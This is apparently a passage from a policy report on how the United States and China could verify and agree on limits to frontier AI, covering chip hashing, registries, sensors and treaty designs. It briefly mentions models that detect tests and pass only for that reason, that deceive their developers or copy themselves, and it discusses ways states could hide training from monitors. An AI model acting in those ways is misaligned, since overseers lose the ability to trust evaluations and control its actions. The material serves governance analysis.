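1. About once every ten days, at a random moment, software built into each chip copies the part of the model that the chip is holding. The owner keeps the copy. The chip keeps a hash, a short code computed from the copy, which doesn't reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them.

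2. The owner keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.

4. For each hash, the owner must produce the training record that explains it. Inspectors test whether that record really leads to the copied piece of the model.

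One piece is enough because it contains millions of numbers that depend on the whole history of the run. An owner would find it very hard to invent an innocent history that ends in exactly those numbers.

Inspectors need to check only a small sample of a country's chips to have a good chance of detecting a forbidden run. Suppose a country owns a million chips and uses 29,000 of them for a run that continues for a month beyond the limit. By then, about 95% of the 29,000 will have saved at least one incriminating hash, so about 2.75% of the country's chips hold evidence. The chance that a random sample of *s* chips misses all of it is 0.9725 to the power *s*, which falls to about 10% at 83 chips.

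Checking chips worldwide would take more work. Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90% chance of detecting any run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. That would require about 232,000 chip checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, 232 inspectors would be needed, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The world probably has more than ten million such chips by now, and the number of inspectors needed would grow in proportion.

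Shavit presents this as a design with unsolved problems. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them. AI chips are also used for other work, such as climate modelling, and their built-in software can't yet reliably distinguish that work from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. An owner with unlimited time alone with a chip can defeat its protections, so inspectors would have to look for physical damage. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, copies of it can spread without this system detecting them.

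### Several kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues set out four questions that inspectors must answer. Did the developer do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the declared data centres do anything else? Are there data centres that nobody declared? A government that wants to cheat will look for the question that inspectors answer worst, so strong evidence on three questions does not make up for weak evidence on the fourth.

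They propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle answer all four: security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and similar quantities, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Anyone cheating would have to evade every layer in place. The proposal draws on published research and 18 interviews with experts. Much of the equipment does not exist yet. They think the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but a determined state could get around the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress.

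### Finding the chips

A chip registry records who owns each chip and where it is, from the factory to the scrapyard. Inspectors check a random sample of the entries in person. A registry shows how much computing power a country has, but not how the country uses it. It would also require companies to reveal their expansion plans and governments to reveal the locations of possible targets, although Washington and Moscow once gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases. New chips would be fairly easy to register, but existing ones are the main gap, since Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite.

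Some governments already have reasons to track chips, but they are the wrong group to run a registry for checking compliance. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, had agreed to combat the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is among the nine. Beijing responded that it opposes closed and exclusive groupings, and it would surely see a registry run by this group as a tool of export control. A registry that both the United States and China could rely on would also have to include the chips China makes for itself.

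Satellites can photograph data centres without anyone's consent, and the images reveal little that an owner could have kept secret anyway. They show large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared images show heat. Electricity records can point to the same sites. Both methods are available now, but neither can show what is happening inside a building, and a site that draws 40 MW could be a factory. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a government can disguise a data centre or put it underground. Hiding one requires more contractors, though, which raises the chance of a leak.

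Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers and check seals and cameras. They can also visit during construction to check that the plans show every room, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" and describes it as the method with the strongest precedent. But visits take a lot of labour, and inspectors cannot see what happens after they leave or tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. A stricter regime would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on sampled chips and constant monitoring, which experts cited in the same paper considered not yet feasible.

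Inspectors visiting a data centre might also learn how the company arranges and connects its machines. Shavit proposes removing the storage from the sampled servers and taking the servers to a neutral site, so that foreign inspectors never enter the data centre.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Security features inside a chip could give the most complete evidence. The chip would run only approved basic software, and that software would sign a certificate recording which program and data had produced a given model. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced some of the necessary features. If the security features worked perfectly, an inspector could confirm what the chip did without seeing the model.

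They do not work perfectly. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's equivalent technologies in 2024, and engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip has left the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This method is also politically difficult because an American company designs most of the chips. Beijing already worries that the H200 contains hidden weaknesses, and would be unlikely to welcome a new model with a reporting function that Washington had asked for.

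Devices placed beside the chips avoid some of these difficulties. Both governments could agree on a simple design, publish it, and take apart a random sample of the devices to check that nobody had added anything. Network taps would record part of the data that passes between machines, and sensors would measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would then compare the readings with what the owner had declared. Precise measurements might need a device for every chip, so millions in total. One for each rack of servers would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide a small project.

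*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, proposes monitoring a data centre's outside connections instead of each machine. A device would record a time-stamped hash of all data going in or out, and the owner would later have to show that its declared work accounts for all of that traffic. The idea is attractive because a data centre has far fewer outside connections than chips. But the method can't show whether the declared work was allowed, and guards would still have to stop people from carrying disks in or out.

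*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is about the electric current that flows into a chip. It cites recordings from Nvidia H200s during training, customer service and unrelated tasks, including some in which training was hidden inside supposed customer service. Hidden training is the right case to study because a country could easily hide a run in a known data centre. But researchers who make such recordings already know what the chip is running, whereas a government could spend months working out how to mislead the sensor.

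The British company Amodo has set up chips with sensors attached for this kind of research. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* points out that the industry figures who called for pacing in July asked the US government to support verification tools. Amodo stands to gain from that support, but the field is short of money. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for one leading type of device in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware methods in 2025.

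Inspectors can check whether a developer has described a training run honestly by repeating a few short stretches of it on chips they trust and seeing whether they get nearly the same result. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. Even honest repetitions differ slightly, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so inspectors have to allow a margin that a cheat might exploit. The check also requires the model, the data and the code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Researchers have tried the basic technique, but making it withstand a hostile government is still an open problem.

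### People who know

The GPT-4 paper credits 287 people, not counting those at Microsoft who supplied the computers. Google's Gemini paper credits 1,254. A government that ordered a secret training run of that size would have to rely on a similar number of people to keep quiet, as well as on builders and technicians.

An agreement could give staff a safe way to report violations. They would see what their employer had declared, meet inspectors in person at regular intervals and be able to report anonymously, perhaps for a reward. Without the regular meetings, a government could stop its citizens from contacting inspectors. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their answers. Both methods are cheap and familiar and could be used soon. Strict limits on the questions would protect most secrets.

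It is hard to know how well whistleblowing would work in China, or in a classified American project. A government can choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and a Chinese engineer who reported a state secret to foreigners would risk a long prison sentence. The number of potential witnesses may also shrink as AI takes over more of the research. Intelligence services don't need the other side's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from such services. But they can't easily share their evidence without revealing how they got it.

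### Checking without learning secrets

Any inspection of a model's internals has to give inspectors an answer without letting them copy the weights or learn other secrets. One way to do this is to use a small computing centre that the two sides guard together. The inspecting side supplies and runs the machines so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the building, the cables and what people carry out so it knows how much information leaves, which could be as little as a "pass" or "fail".

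Arms control has used the same principle. American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk had an X-ray machine that showed just enough of a container's contents to tell a permitted missile from a banned one. For AI, Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in which security features in chips kept both the model and the test questions confidential. But those three organisations were cooperating, whereas a Chinese ministry and an American company would each have to assume the other was trying to break in.

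A fixed list of tests leaks the least information, but it doesn't let inspectors follow up on anything unexpected. Human experts can investigate further, but they also learn more that could leak. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might one day carry out inspections, because their operators could erase the agents' memory afterwards. Both governments would first have to trust the agents, even though the agreement itself would be about whether AI can be trusted.

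The two sides would also have to decide how much to publish about the methods of checking. If everyone can study a sensor's design, each side can be confident that it doesn't spy, but a cheat can also look for ways to evade it. Baker and colleagues think a mixture of public and secret checks may be best.

### Which promises inspectors could check

| Promise | What inspectors must find out | Most useful methods | Main gap |
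|---|---|---|---|
| No unapproved training above a limit | whether any large run took place | chip registry, sensors, random sampling | training disguised as other work |
| Tests before release | whether the tests were genuine and covered the released model | hashes of the weights, jointly guarded computers | models that the developer uses only internally |
| No AI help with biological weapons | whether safeguards work on every large service | tests and samples of answers | private copies of open-weight models |
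| Human control of military decisions | what officers and software do in practice | intelligence, interviews | military secrecy |
| Aligned models | how a model behaves in situations nobody has tested | none that is reliable | no agreed measure |

Researchers have worked out a nearly complete system for checking only one of these promises, a limit on training. The proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) to halt the development of superintelligence relies on such a limit and would track AI chips. The system needs so many methods because it also has to search for violations that may not exist.

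A duty to test would be easier to check, because developers can show evidence that they complied. Inspectors would need to confirm that a particular model was given a particular test, but wouldn't need to find every data centre in China. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American ones are closed, the burden would fall mostly on American developers. The reverse is true for internal models. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, while in China no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Under version 3.0 of China's non-binding safety framework, developers should validate safety during training. Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but they answer to the government whose compliance is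 in question.

Promises about military use are much harder to check, because armies don't need 29,000 chips to run a finished model. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and they accept that small systems may be enough for many narrow military purposes. The same model can summarise supply reports and pick targets. Inspectors could watch a drone wait for an officer's approval in an exercise, but a software update could remove that step the next day. Warhead counts can't change that quickly, because warheads take time to build. To check the pledge that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, foreigners would need to see how each army makes decisions in battle, and neither army is likely to allow that.

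Alignment is hard to check even with full access and a cooperative developer. A test covers only a sample of situations, but a promise that a model is aligned covers all of them, including those in which the model detects no monitoring. A model may also pass only because it detected the test. Inspectors could instead check whether the developer ran an agreed set of tests or spent a third of its research budget on safety, as the scientists who met near Oxford in 2023 proposed. But a company could do both and still release a dangerous model. It could also relabel ordinary product research as safety work, since some research serves both purposes.

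### Would Washington and Beijing accept inspectors?

The first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit strategic weapons, in 1972, restricted missile launchers, which satellites could count. Moscow had long regarded inspectors as spies, and inspections came 15 years later, with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Negotiators on AI could likewise begin with what they can already see, though satellite images show far less about data centres than they did about missile silos.

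China has never joined a treaty that limits the size of its nuclear arsenal. In 2020 it refused to enter American-Russian arms talks because its own arsenal was so much smaller, and in July 2024 it suspended separate arms talks with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, argues that China is trying to reach nuclear parity before it negotiates, and that it may similarly see demands for openness about AI as a covert way to hold it back.

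China accepts foreign inspectors in other fields. International teams visit its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the IAEA inspects some of its civilian nuclear sites. In 2022, after Congress had threatened to expel Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, Beijing let American accounting inspectors examine the companies' audit files in Hong Kong. This may be the most useful precedent for AI, because the files were commercially sensitive, the inspectors came from a rival country, and China agreed because refusal would have cost its companies a great deal.

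The United States is also selective about which inspections it accepts. In 2001 it rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect its drug companies' secrets. American law also lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds. Private companies own most American AI data centres, so foreign inspectors would need the companies' consent or a law that lets them in.

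China and the United States have allowed inspections where they had little to lose, but both believe the stakes are much higher in AI. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the charge groundless. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that an account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks themselves could become a form of containment.

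Inspectors from a neutral country might be more acceptable because each side would have less reason to fear theft. But a neutral body would lack a great power's intelligence services and take longer to set up. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national inspection office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

Former officials doubt that any of this will happen soon. Kimmel asked former officials who had taken part in talks with China, and people involved in unofficial talks, to rate twelve possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The officials' experience gives their view considerable weight, but they were judging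 what talks could achieve in the present political climate, which a serious accident might change quickly.

Some Chinese and Western researchers are preparing for that possibility together. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discussed how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust, and cautioned that these methods vary in maturity and need further testing. The two governments could test a sensor without using a real data centre. Each could give its own engineers the same sensor and a few racks of ordinary chips, and ask them to fool it. Both would find out whether the sensor works before relying on it, and neither would have to let foreigners into its facilities. But under current export rules, the Americans would need a licence to give the sensor to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

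## Designs for an international agreement

Inspectors could probably catch a large forbidden training run, but governments first have to decide what to forbid, who runs the inspections and what happens to a country that cheats. Researchers, company heads and governments have proposed at least seven kinds of arrangement.

| Design | Who joins first | What it requires | Who checks | What happens to a violator | Why Washington and Beijing might accept |
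|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | any willing states | common standards, inspection of the largest projects | international inspectors | a report to a political body | each learns what the other is building |
| Joint laboratory like CERN | states that pay for it | shared research; in the strict version, no frontier work elsewhere | staff from all members | loss of access | neither gets left behind |
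| Certification of countries | states with AI industries | national laws that meet a common standard | auditors who examine governments | loss of trade in chips and AI products | access to markets |
| Red lines | all states | bans on a few uses or abilities | undecided | undecided | neither wants the things on the list |
| Coalition of democracies | the US and its allies | chip controls, common standards | the members | continued exclusion | the US keeps its lead; China gets AI's benefits once it can't win |
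| Deterrence by sabotage | nobody signs | no bid for dominance through AI | intelligence services | rivals attack the project | each fears the other's attack |
| Halt on superintelligence | the US and China | limits on training, chips and research | a joint body and both countries' own services | sanctions, then sabotage or force | each fears disaster more than it wants to win |

### Why some treaties have inspectors

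The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together in the 1960s, while backing opposite sides in Vietnam. They could because the treaty mainly restrained other countries. States without the bomb promised not to build one and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear plants. In return they could buy civilian nuclear technology. The five states that already had the bomb, including China, accept inspections only where they choose to. It also helped that a uranium enrichment plant is hard to build and run in secret, and that the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened leaders. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites that estimate to explain why governments accepted such intrusive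 checks.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, visit great powers as well as smaller states. By the time it took effect, armies had found gas of little use against a protected enemy, the Cold War was over, and the chemical industry had helped design the inspections. American manufacturers urged the Senate to ratify the treaty because it bars members from trading certain chemicals with non-members. Inspections did not guarantee compliance, as Syria joined in 2013 but used chemical weapons again, and Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions against it in 2017.

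The ozone treaty began in 1985 as a framework convention that set no limits. Two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which cut production of the chemicals that destroy ozone. A few companies made most of these chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and scientists had just discovered the hole over Antarctica. The protocol also restricted members' trade with non-members. China joined the protocol only in 1991, after rich countries had promised a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change.

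The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Nixon had already given up American biological weapons, which his advisers thought had little military value, so the United States lost little by accepting a promise nobody could check. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Inspection would also have been difficult, because the work fits in a small laboratory and the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

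Reaching a new AI ability takes thousands of chips at first, which makes it like uranium enrichment. A few years later a small cluster is enough, and it is more like biology. An AI treaty would also have to restrain the two leading powers from the start, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not attempt.

### An inspectorate

OpenAI's founders proposed an agency like the IAEA in 2023, and some governments have now taken up the idea. On 21 September 2026, 22 signatories led by Finland and Norway published a declaration in New York. They wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and they wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider creating an institution that could set standards, allow verification and convene states when models pass certain capability thresholds, according to Diario de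 Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026). The declaration does not call for slower development.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would like the UN to have a body similar to the IAEA. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that he is leaving other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because it carries the UN's name. Germany supports the plan, but the United States, China, Britain, France and Italy had not signed.

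One candidate for UN secretary-general has called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In late November, the current secretary-general asked countries to put AI safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). His term ends this month, so his successor will have to press countries to meet that deadline.

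The comparison with the IAEA is weakest on inspection and enforcement, which matter most. The agency's compulsory inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China. The IAEA also can't punish violators itself. Its board reports violations to the Security Council, where both countries have a veto. Supporters can reply that the IAEA started small. It opened in 1957, 13 years before the NPT took effect and gave it most of its inspection work. An AI agency could likewise spend its first years on test methods and incident reports.

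Some people fear that an agency with power to stop any AI project would become dangerous in the wrong hands. The scientists' Venice statement of 2024 partly addresses this fear by leaving enforcement to national authorities. An international body that only coordinated those authorities would be hard to abuse, but slow to stop a determined government.

### A joint laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the model for two different proposals. In the more modest one, governments would fund a shared laboratory for AI safety research. The stricter one, MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, would make a multinational laboratory the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

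A joint AI laboratory is most plausible for work that rivals can share safely, such as test protocols and methods of verification. CERN's members agreed in the 1950s to publish its results and do no military work, but they gave up little because new particles had no immediate commercial or military use. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, is a closer precedent because both the United States and China belong to it. But fusion power is still decades from the market, whereas a better way to train an AI agent could be in a product within months.

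The exclusive laboratory would end the race between companies by replacing them. It would also put the world's most powerful technology under one management, and members would fight over who controlled it. Its defenders can say that a few executives already have much of that power and answer to fewer people than an international board would. That is a fair criticism of the present situation, but Washington and Beijing would still need a way to agree on a director.

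### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation should certify countries, not companies or models. Each government would pass laws that met an agreed standard and supervise its own developers. The organisation would audit the government, so foreign inspectors would not need to see any company's models. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or to buy products containing AI from them.

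Similar pressure works in banking. The Financial Action Task Force, to which both China and the United States belong, lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and Pakistan changed a series of laws before it got off the list in 2022. Members of an AI agreement could not treat the United States or China this way, though. If either stayed out, the members would have to cut off much of their trade with one of the world's two largest economies. If either joined and cheated, the auditors would face enormous pressure to ignore it.

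The certification scheme could still stop third countries from attracting developers with lax rules, which would suit both China and the United States. The US government already makes chip sales to some countries conditional on reporting. But the scheme would do much less to reduce the rivalry between China and the United States, especially since it covers only civilian AI and would not restrict the systems their militaries train.

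### A short list of bans

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with ways to enforce them. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. With less than a month left, no such agreement exists. The closest is the American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons, which predates the call.

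Lists of red lines for AI tend to mix bans on what people do with AI and bans on how models behave. A government can order its officers not to let AI launch a missile, but to stop models from deceiving their developers, it can only require tests, which a model may detect. Supporters of red lines can answer that developers should have to show, before release, that a system will stay within them. This puts the burden of proof on the people who know the system best, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

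An American and a Chinese scholar made narrower proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, with added protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also called for a military hotline for AI incidents and a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* notes that neither government has endorsed the proposals. The case for a common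 definition seemed stronger two months later, when Bessent gave two versions of the Shenzhen pledge.

Others would begin with procedure. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, from the newsletter Sinocism, suggests that Bessent and He Lifeng lead quarterly meetings in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland. They would discuss only dangers to both countries, such as accidental nuclear escalation and engineered diseases. The author wrote the proposal with OpenAI's Astra, arguing that AI should have a say in talks about AI.

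Singapore has suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, and an institution that would set technical standards and verify compliance. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks the superpower rivalry and the money at stake make it too late to call for a halt, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. He wants every country to have a meaningful role, not just those with the best models. The convention could start with general duties and add limits later, as the ozone treaty did. But the limits might never be added, and sceptics will expect that outcome unless a group of states with influence over chips or markets pushes for them.

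### A coalition that offers China terms

Dario Amodei's 2024 plan for an "entente" of democracies reverses the usual order, since China would join only after losing the AI race. It is the easiest plan to begin because the United States could start without Beijing's consent.

An agreement that kept China permanently second in AI would have discouraging precedents. In 1946 the United States offered to hand over its atomic weapons once an international authority controlled everyone else's nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw this as a plan to preserve the American monopoly, refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three large warships for every five American or British ones. Japan accepted, came to resent the treaty, and gave notice in 1934. Chinese leaders would probably see such terms in much the same way.

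The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the best example of how pressure can lead to an agreement. In 1983 NATO began to deploy new missiles in Europe, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Four years later the two sides agreed to destroy the whole class of missiles. But the treaty required both sides to give up the same weapons, so a similar offer to China would have to limit American AI as well.

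### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state tried to build AI that could dominate its rivals, they would spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply and, if necessary, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and concludes that neither side should try for dominance, since each can expect sabotage. Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang had told Trump two months before it was published that America must win the AI war.

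States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike Iran, China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. It is also much harder to tell when an AI project has gone too far than to detect a nuclear missile launch. A government may start a war over an ordinary commercial model, or wait so long that the developer has already copied the weights elsewhere. An accident like the Hugging Face attack could also be mistaken for sabotage and provoke a response.

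Defenders of the idea can argue that these dangers exist whether or not anyone writes a strategy about them, and that governments would do better to discuss them openly. Governments could agree on what would trigger an attack, build data centres away from cities and let each other see enough to rule out the worst possibilities. Deterrence would then need the information sharing that a treaty would provide.

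Deterrence also depends on the system's builders being able to control it. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that superintelligent AI would pursue its own aims, whereas the security system relies on people controlling the most dangerous weapons. On that view, the only safe agreement is one that prevents anyone from building such AI.

### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

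Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out such a treaty in 15 articles, with a commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. They want to prevent its development until researchers know how to align it, which could take decades. Their main limits apply to the computing power used in training:

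| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | the developer reports it in advance, uses approved methods and gets written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| below 10²² FLOP | free |
| further training of a model older than the agreement | banned above 10²³ FLOP |

Training GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute as the plan's upper limit, so nobody could train a new model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues count the loss of America's lead as a drawback of the plan, but China might object that the plan preserves that lead, since the best American models would stay in use and Chinese developers could no longer train models to surpass them. One possible reply is that a fixed gap of several months is less dangerous to China than a race it may lose, particularly if the United States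 also gave China access to the models.

**Chips.** Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. (The American rule of November 2026 on remote access sets a limit about 47 times higher.) Sixteen H100s would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them. Countries would have 120 days to find and consolidate all such clusters. This deadline conflicts with the document's own timetable, under which authorities would monitor clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth, but would still be tracking down the smallest in the second year. A country that followed the timetable could therefore be in breach of the deadline for well over a year.

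The chip rules also contain the draft's most attractive offer to Beijing. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, so most American controls on chip sales to China would end. But sales of chipmaking machines would still need approval from both the United States and China, and the draft restricts research into better chips, which would hold back China's effort to catch up in chipmaking.

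Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods, training across scattered sites and more efficient chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish any prohibited research, though work on particular applications such as drug discovery could continue. Scher and colleagues dislike these restrictions but consider them necessary, because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on chips. At the recent rate of progress, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today could be trained on sixteen chips in a week a little over four years from now. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of computing at which a rule stops working.

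An agreement to restrict AI research would have a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that verification should be easier because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can push the frontier forward. But AI may soon do much of this research itself, which would leave officials fewer people to interview. A ban on better training methods could also catch alignment work such as learning from human feedback, and officials would have to decide whether to treat such work as alignment or as a better training method.

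An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would decide by consensus, and any member could veto decisions by the technical body below it. A country that suspected a secret site in another could request an inspection, which would take place within 24 hours of the council's approval. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

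Since the council needs consensus, China and the United States could each block an inspection of a suspected site on their own territory, or a finding that they had broken the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection requested by a member country goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it, although no country is known to have requested one. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this weakness in its inspections.

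If a country kept building forbidden AI, others could impose sanctions and then take "protective actions", from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. A member could act alone on credible evidence, but only in public and as a last resort. It could not seize territory, and other members would promise not to retaliate for a justified attack. Smaller countries would face pressure from the whole coalition. Between the United States and China, though, the treaty would ultimately be enforced by the same threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, but it would define when sabotage is legitimate.

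Other countries have good reason to worry about a treaty that two governments control. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need signatures from an American and a Chinese official, and Brazil could recommend changes to the rules but not vote on them. Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that their system could help authoritarian governments, but reply that without it, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could control superintelligence. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is near and someone can control it, but it is less comforting to a country that never had a chance of building it and would now depend on two foreign governments.

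The draft also reflects what AI could do in August 2025. Its limits apply mainly to training because existing models did not then clearly seem able to speed up AI research by much. Scher and colleagues wrote that if models that could do so appeared, governments would have to control their use too. A year later, Amodei said that AI was doing much of the work of building its successors. If he is right, halting new training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to check what existing models were working on.

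Scher and colleagues outline six stages, so the two governments would not have to agree to everything at once. The first is a declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The second adds secure channels and yearly confidential reports on major systems. The third and fourth introduce limits and inspections, and the last two are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence carefully.

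### How an agreement would end

A government will hesitate to accept limits if it can't see how they would be lifted. Finke examined earlier treaties, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none named criteria for ending the treaty altogether. He recommends that AI limits last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. This postpones the hardest question to a time when scientists should know more. But developers who expect the limits to expire can use that period to prepare to race.

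Countries also want a way out in an emergency. Finke suggests four months' notice, roughly the time it took to build the fastest-built frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months' notice and would require a departing country to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. They acknowledge finding little precedent for this. A short notice period makes the agreement easier to sign but also to abandon. A 12-month period would make leaving so difficult that a US president might never ask the Senate to approve the treaty.

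### Where the designs stand

| Step | Designs | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared principles | the 22-signatory declaration; the first text of a framework convention | neither the US nor China had signed the declaration |
| 2. Exchange of information | a permanent US–China dialogue; a military hotline for AI | the two have agreed on talks and an incident channel |
| 3. Common testing standards | certification; a modest inspectorate; a joint safety laboratory | allies test models together, but not with China |
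| 4. Bans on particular uses | red lines | one statement on nuclear weapons, without treaty force |
| 5. Limits on development | a strong inspectorate; an exclusive laboratory; the halt | proposals only |

The coalition of democracies would begin with an agreement among allies at step 3 of the ladder, and might later offer China an agreement at any step. Sabotage isn't on the ladder because it doesn't involve an agreement.

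AI currently meets the two physical conditions that helped earlier treaties. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and large training runs are hard to hide. Both advantages shrink as China builds its own supply chain and algorithms improve. Industry support is partial, since Amodei and Altman want to pace AI development and Zuckerberg doesn't. Chips could also be offered to countries that join, but Washington mostly uses them to put pressure on China.

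The political conditions for an agreement are further from being met. Companies could give up ozone-destroying chemicals because they had substitutes, but AI has none, and no army considers it militarily unimportant. No AI incident has frightened both governments the way the Cuban missile crisis frightened the United States and the Soviet Union. The Hugging Face attack alarmed the industry, but it injured nobody and involved no Chinese company.

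The promise not to attack infrastructure first needs fewer of these conditions than a limit on training does. China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and neither country would have to open its data centres to inspectors. But it would be hard to prove who had broken the promise, and both governments would have to give up an option their militaries may want in a war over Taiwan.
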